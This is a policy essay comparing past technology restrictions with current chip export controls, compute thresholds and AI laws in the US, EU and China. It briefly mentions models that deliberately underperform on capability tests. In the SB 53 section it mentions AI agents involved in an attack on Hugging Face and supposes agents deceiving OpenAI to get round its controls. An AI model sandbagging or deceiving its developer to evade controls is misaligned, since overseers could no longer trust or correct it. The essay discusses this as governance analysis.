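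Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* traces Kennedy's fear to a secret study that named eight countries likely to acquire nuclear weapons: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them built bombs, and South Africa later dismantled its six.

The main restriction on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share them, and the other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty was weak at first because France and China stayed out and inspectors checked only the sites that a country declared. After India's test in 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on a list of items they would sell only to buyers that accepted inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union protected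 allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and countries that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. In the 1990s, after the discovery of a secret Iraqi programme, the agency drew up stricter inspection rules, which 140 states have accepted.

Kennedy's forecast probably makes these measures look more effective than they were. Yusuf (2016) reviewed decades of predictions and found that experts had been far too alarmed and that countries able to build a bomb often had good reasons not to. Most of them decided against it, according to Asterisk as well. The treaty and the alliances were among their reasons, but it is hard to say how much difference these made.

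Suleyman calls nuclear weapons only a partial exception to his law, because thousands remain deployed and there have been many accidents and close calls. These facts show that the weapons are still dangerous, but not that they spread. His argument is stronger for the countries that already had them. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 warheads aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. The START treaties, which let each side inspect the other's forces, then helped reduce the numbers, and SIPRI now estimates that there are 12,187 warheads worldwide. This is the nearest precedent for two rivals limiting their own most powerful technology, but they made the deepest cuts only after the rivalry had eased. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022, and the last of the treaties expired in February 2026.

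The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain too. SIPRI reports that the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, which MIRI cites as a precedent, led to the end of continuous international monitoring there. Using force to uphold a treaty can therefore leave inspectors without access. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) recounts how the treaty's review conference deadlocked over Iran in May 2026. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed over other regional disputes.

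Even if the treaty eventually fails, it will have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) notes that defenders of the treaty consider the rate of spread as important as the number of nuclear states. When weapons spread slowly, governments have longer to set up hotlines, improve safeguards against accidents and get used to one another's behaviour.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy worldwide. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites researchers who conclude from this that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead would have the same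 problem.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons and now has 190 members, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a huge secret programme to genetically engineer germs into better weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to start the programme to between 1969 and 1971, around the time President Nixon shut down the American one. Zilinskas thinks a leading Soviet general probably persuaded doubters by claiming that the Americans had only moved their work into companies and universities. Without inspections, neither side could easily prove such a claim wrong.

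The programme was easy to hide because an ordinary biotechnology industry needs much the same laboratories and skills. Part of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian organisation. Western governments learned the truth from a defector in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to denying it.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the Arms Control Association, the American negotiator said that inspectors might expose companies' trade secrets but had "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at suspicious sites abroad. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of their own work.

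The convention banning chemical weapons, by contrast, has had inspectors since it took effect in 1997. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that verification is essential. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the best models for binding limits on AI. Yet Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, declared a programme for destruction, and went on using chemical weapons despite inspections. Armies may also have given up these weapons more willingly because they had others that worked better.

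### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards that matched the risk of each experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on this approach for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the next few years as the work proved safer than people had feared. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

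*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the moratorium on recombinant DNA research as "universally observed". That may be true of scientists who published their work, but the Soviet government was already planning to use the same techniques in weapons. The pause worked among open laboratories because few people had the necessary skills, most of them depended on public grants, and they were giving up only a few months of work and knew what would end the pause. Asilomar is a good precedent for a short delay while people work out safeguards, but it provides little evidence of whether scientists would accept a long one.

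Restraint has lasted longer for heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. The editing tool CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. At an international summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos before the method was safe and had broad public support. Dozens of countries forbid the practice. In November 2018, news broke that a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

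Grace finds this case notable because countries have held back without a treaty, even though edited children might give them a competitive advantage. But that advantage is still speculative, editing can damage other parts of the DNA, and most parents who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having embryos screened. The case would be stronger evidence of restraint if countries still held back once editing was safe and offered something that screening cannot. The breach came to light only after the twins were born, so there may be others that nobody has discovered.

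### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required countries to halve CFC production and later to end it almost completely. Every country has joined, production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

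A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the switch, and treaty members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Cheating was hard to hide because CFCs mix into the air and scientists can measure them far from the factory. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

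Of these cases, this one came closest to permanently preventing something with a large market, but people could keep refrigeration and had to give up only one way of doing it.

### Printing

Attempts to control printing did much worse, although some lasted a long time. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of nearly all printing in the country. Later decrees capped the number of printers and required official approval before publication. Secret presses and foreign printers supplied banned books anyway. The system collapsed in 1641, shortly before the civil war. Parliament then revived it, but it lapsed for good in 1695.

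Controls on printing failed because a press fitted in a cellar, readers would pay for forbidden books, and printers in the Netherlands were beyond the crown's reach. The controls still made it riskier and more expensive to publish dissent for more than a century, so they partly delayed its spread even though they couldn't stop it. The delay mainly served a government that wanted to silence its critics.

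### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Grace thinks economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought" and that people overestimate how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. She cites resistance to nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Some inventions go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

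One reply is that few of these technologies promised anything like the gains from AI. Cloning a person would earn almost nothing, and Fleming's contemporaries did not know what penicillin would be worth, whereas AI companies already have paying customers and investors who expect much more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for stronger examples, collecting cases in which somebody gave up substantial value out of concern for harm to others. The most impressive is geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But a cooler climate would benefit everyone, including people who had not paid for it, so no company could collect most of that value, while an AI company can charge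 each user.

Grace also argues that a superintelligence likely to destroy its makers would be worthless to them, so they would have no economic incentive to build it. Like Miotti's similar argument about governments, this will not persuade anyone who expects to stay in control.

Her list refutes the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. It cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because she chose technologies that people had resisted, just as Suleyman chose ones that had spread.

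### How AI compares

| Case | Producers | Visibility | Substitutes | Commercial value | Military value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A few states | High for tests and large plants | Protection by an ally | Low for bombs, higher for power | Very high | Much slower spread |
| Biological weapons | Many possible states | Very low | Other weapons | Low for weapons, high for biotechnology | Uncertain | Large secret breach |
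| Chemical weapons | Many possible states | Moderate | Other weapons | Low for weapons, high for chemicals | Limited | Declared stocks destroyed, some breaches |
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories at first | High among scientists who published | Safer experiments | High, but distant in 1974 | Some | Short delay, then regulated use |
| CFCs | A few large companies | High, through air samples | Good | High | Low | Almost complete phase-out |
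| Heritable gene editing | Many possible laboratories | Low | Embryo screening | Uncertain | Low | Broad restraint, one known breach |
| Printing | Many small presses | Low for presses, high for books | Poor | High | Some, as propaganda | Delay, then failure |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | High for data centres, low for methods | Partial, such as specialised AI | Very high | Potentially very high | Undecided |

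Frontier AI shares some of the features that made past technologies easier to restrict. Few companies can build the most capable models, and doing so takes scarce equipment and large buildings. Asterisk compares computing power to enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials a country needs to make a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objects that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. That is a good objection to controlling AI in general, but a weaker one to limiting the few companies at the frontier.

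Other features of AI seem closer to those of technologies that restrictions failed to contain. People can copy a finished model even more easily than a book. Research on dangerous abilities can look like ordinary commercial work, as Soviet weapons research did. A better training method is as hard for outsiders to detect as a new strain of bacteria. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that most uses of AI will probably be commercial or only indirectly military, and that AI is harder than nuclear technology to keep from others.

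The most worrying difference between AI and these earlier technologies is that AI has both commercial and military value. Companies could not sell nuclear weapons to the public, and no army depended on CFCs. None of the successful restrictions had to overcome commercial and military demand at full strength together, as restrictions on AI would.

Substitutes could weaken both motives for building superintelligence. If specialised systems can find new drugs and run factories nearly as well as a superintelligence could, giving up superintelligence would be more like replacing CFCs than abandoning refrigeration. Aguirre's proposal to build powerful tools instead depends on specialised systems being good enough. That is more plausible for medicine than for military planning or AI research, where a more general system might have a decisive advantage.

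These comparisons favour limits on building the next frontier models over limits on copying existing ones, and suggest that delay is a more realistic aim than permanent prevention. Even delay requires governments to act in time. Asterisk points out that the nuclear rules took about three decades and several shocks to become strong, and governments may not have that long with AI. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol only two years after scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole, partly because they already had a forum in which to negotiate the cuts. They had signed a framework treaty on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the discovery was published.

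## Whether chips, model weights and training runs can still be controlled

To delay the next frontier models, governments would have to control the chips used for training, the training runs, or the resulting weights. Chips are the easiest to control because they are expensive physical objects that very few companies know how to make.

### From lithography to the data centre

An AI chip depends on several kinds of supplier before anyone can train a model on it.

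| Stage | What the suppliers do | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Build machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication | Turn silicon wafers into chips | TSMC (Taiwan), for almost all the most advanced AI chips |
| Memory | Make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
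| Design | Draw up the circuits and sell the finished chips | Nvidia, AMD, and Google with Broadcom |
| Data centres | Install the chips and power and cool them | Many operators, though few can build the largest sites |

Control is easiest at the top of the table, where a government needs the cooperation of one or two companies and their home countries. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories use older types of machine. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is limited to manufacturing processes several years behind TSMC's. It hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but according to Epoch AI its first AI chip made that way will not arrive until 2030.

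For now, Huawei is even shorter of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia's output about 200 times the computing power of Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

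Chinese AI companies therefore have a strong reason to get foreign chips, which are much harder to control once a data centre has bought them.

### Export controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, loosened the rules. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, and for similar products. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and buyers must document who uses the chips and keep outsiders from using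 them remotely.

That cap is large compared with what China can make. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, calculated that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration approved every newly eligible chip. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that sales of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. These figures describe what the rule might permit, and actual sales could be far lower.

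Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had been using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent arranged to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a cloud company in Japan for $1.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in other data centres in Southeast Asia.

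A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

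TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, it was using roughly seven times the new limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

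Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners. Banks have long had similar duties, but criminals still open accounts through shell companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese firms remote access to American chips. A customer could also avoid the limit, which applies to one data centre or a linked group, by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. This would work better for running finished models than for training a large one.

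ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a scheme for identifying customers, the American government cannot know how China uses computing power, or how companies get round the existing rules. From a licence application, the government can learn which customers a data centre has recognised as Chinese, but little about those who hide their ownership and nothing about what an American or European customer is training. A cap on training runs would require cloud providers to report every large customer, whatever its nationality.

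Congress may soon tighten the controls again. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would make it harder for China to buy chipmaking equipment from foreign suppliers, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three bills in August.

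### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. One option uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. The signal cannot have travelled faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

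A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem closer only if somebody extracts its key and answers from another machine. If a chip stops replying, an inspector has to visit it.

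The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says it put nothing in writing.

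The bill has several weaknesses. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. Rehman also notes that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Location checks would not have caught INF Tech either, because its chips were where they were supposed to be.

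### Horinger and Colossus 2

The size of China's data centres is the clearest sign that the controls have had some effect. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had the equivalent of about 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind the largest sites.

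The gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, Horinger will have about 3% of the largest site's capacity by then.

Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a powerful model. If its chips run at half their top 8-bit speed and can all work on one model, the site performs

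81,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 8 × 10^19 operations a second

and completes 10^26 operations in about two weeks, or a month at the higher precision that many training runs use. Colossus 2 would need a day or two. A company with more computing power can run many more experiments and serve many more customers, but a Chinese developer with a good method could still carry out the final training run.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is now helping to make Huawei's chips more useful. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, and that they already handle substantial live traffic. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that the companies need each other because DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading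 AI laboratory to show what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips must exchange results for weeks without failing. SemiAnalysis' older *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But each Huawei chip used to run models for customers can free an Nvidia chip for training. Export controls have also given DeepSeek's engineers a reason to improve Huawei's software, which could make later controls less effective.

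### Why compute thresholds erode

Controls on chips limit how much computing power a country or company has. A compute threshold limits how much of it goes into one model, and it becomes less useful as developers learn to train with less. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a model takes C operations to train today, then after t years a model of the same ability takes

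C ÷ 6^t

The table starts from 10^26 operations, the figure used in California's and New York's AI laws, and applies the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumed for its draft treaty.

| Years from now | Operations needed at a sixfold yearly gain | At a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

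A model that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in about two and a half years at the faster rate, or a little over four at the slower rate. The same trend weakens the new limit on renting chips. A customer with 760 H100s running at half speed would need more than four years to complete 10^26 operations, but only about a week for 4.6 × 10^23.

These rates are averages, and small developers may not benefit fully from them, because some methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones and companies can keep their best methods secret. Even so, *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power and data. MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training because these efficiency gains matter so much.

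The 10^26 threshold is already out of date, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train. Kaplan disclosed this on 4 December and added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders would therefore have thought that a 10^26 rule covered models it would have missed. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since companies need it for experiments as well as for training the final model. That is a better argument for controlling a company's total supply of chips than for capping each training run.

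Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in smaller developers. If an H100 running at half speed costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $56 million, which only a large company or a well-funded start-up would spend. A run of 4.6 × 10^23 operations costs about $260,000. If regulators cut the threshold that far, they would have to supervise universities and many small companies, most of which would be doing nothing dangerous.

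The alternative is to measure what a model can do. A capability threshold does not become outdated as training gets cheaper, but inspectors need access to the model and the skill to test it, and they have to allow for the possibility that it deliberately underperforms. Pretraining loss is easier to measure but does not capture what a model gains from later training. A rival government cannot measure either by satellite. When tests of a finished model reveal a dangerous ability, its weights already exist and somebody could steal them.

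The two kinds of threshold work better together. A regulator could use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which developers must report and accept testing, and use the test results to decide whether they may continue. Small developers would have some paperwork but no ban, and the regulator would not need to know in advance exactly how much computation is dangerous. Developers below the compute threshold would still escape attention, so the threshold would have to come down over time.

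### Stolen, copied and published weights

A thief who takes a frontier model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits a second. If the company limits data leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, sending the same file takes three months, which gives security staff time to notice. This limit helps much less against an employee who can reach a backup copy. Anthropic decided to delay its next models partly to protect their weights, which suggests that even a leading company does not yet think its security is good enough.

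Anyone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and many chips to run thousands of copies. Chip controls can therefore limit the damage from a theft, although a small group that needs only a few copies could manage with very little hardware.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, saves money because the answers already reflect the original developer's expensive training. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Developers can look for suspicious patterns of questions, close accounts and hide a model's detailed reasoning. They cannot stop distillation entirely while they sell access, since a rival's questions can look much like an ordinary customer's.

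The United States briefly planned to control exports of model weights. JD Supra describes a January 2025 rule that covered some advanced models with private weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that a November 2026 rule removed the export category for weights. Security at the frontier companies now matters more because it is the main barrier to theft.

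Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so securing them no longer helps. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer cannot add a safeguard that users are unable to remove. Limits are therefore effective only before publication. One example is a rule requiring developers to test open-weight models more thoroughly than models they can withdraw.

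In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. Test scores may understate their lag if their developers tune them to well-known tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the leading models' scores rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. A three-month lag therefore leaves defenders facing a larger difference in ability than it used to.

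Compute thresholds do little to stop new open-weight models from coming close to today's frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of a 10^26 threshold.

### How much delay controls could buy

A rough formula connects a shortage of chips to a delay. If one developer has k times as much computing power as another, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the smaller developer can train today's leading model after

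ln k ÷ ln g years

Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. For that gap, the formula gives a delay of about 18 months if g is 6 and about 29 months if g is 3. It assumes that the leader uses all its capacity for one model and that the follower learns every new method as it appears. Neither assumption is quite true, and the first makes the estimated delay too long.

The observed lag is shorter. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Rented chips, legal imports and distillation probably explain some of the difference, as does the fact that many leading models need less than 10^26 operations. Current chip controls probably delay China by a few months to a year. Strict enforcement of the November rule and a ban on Blackwell sales might extend the delay toward 18 months. For groups that only want to use a dangerous model, the delay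 lasts until somebody publishes or leaks one good enough.

Faster research would shorten all of these estimates. If AI doubled the rate of efficiency progress, raising g from 6 to 36, the 18 months would shrink to nine. This is a realistic possibility because METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR measured overall ability and not efficiency alone.

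A joint American and Chinese limit could last longer, because both governments would be trying to stop secret projects, and because the factories that make advanced chips are few and easy to find. But neither government could rely on a fixed compute cap for more than two to four years without lowering it or also slowing research.

The most useful new measurement would be the gap, in months, between the best frontier model and the best model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. An independent laboratory could test such models every few months on new, unpublished tasks, which would make it much harder to tune models to the tests. If the gap were a year or more and growing, chip controls would be more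 valuable than estimated above. If it shrank to three months while Huawei still made about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia, the controls would be delaying China very little.

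## Whether existing rules already amount to a framework

Export controls affect who can buy chips, but they don't restrict what an American company trains on the chips it owns. Other rules already apply to these companies, and President Trump has resisted calls for more. When he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei signed the Accord but also wants binding law. To serve as a framework, the existing rules have to cover every stage at which a model could do harm, including the months before anyone outside the company can use it.

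### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page Accord. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord is not specifically about systems far more capable than people. It calls for four layers of oversight at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

1. Controls. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, looks for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the model does not hack into systems in unintended ways.

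2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.

3. An outside auditor. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.

4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and see that the company acts on them.

The signatories had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now promised to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

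The Accord covers training as well as release, which most of the laws do not. But it does not specify any audit result that would oblige a company to stop, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Trump called the promises "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). They might also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over deceptive claims, which could include announcing an audit that never took place. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer has signed the Accord.

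Under a separate federal scheme, based on an executive order of 2 June, the government can test an advanced model during the 30 days before its launch if the developer volunteers it (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The threshold for testing is classified. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the scheme. Keeping the threshold secret may make it harder for developers to train a model to stay just below it, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that a company has skipped a test.

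### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this class if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

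These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, decide what they would do at each level, and send the AI Office a report on each new model when they put it on the market. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with European law. The document says that the company's older internal framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on a compute threshold.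 Of the two, regulators can enforce only the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company measures catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using its models internally. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

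SB 53's most useful feature is that it makes a company's promises legally binding, because the state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. Its weakness is that the company decides what to promise and can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

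The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, that is about 13 minutes of revenue. The largest European fine for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

The compute threshold would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, going by Kaplan's figures. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updated definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

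SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The attack would also have counted if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn their managers or the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but it does not protect warnings to outside evaluators such as METR.

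New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is now close to California's law, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which would have been the strongest restriction on releases in either state.

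### China

China regulates AI mainly as a public information service. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. The tests mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service.

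A Chinese company therefore needs the state's permission to launch a chatbot, which no American company needs at home. But the Interim Measures exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a highly capable model for its own use without registering it under these rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which officials revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance.

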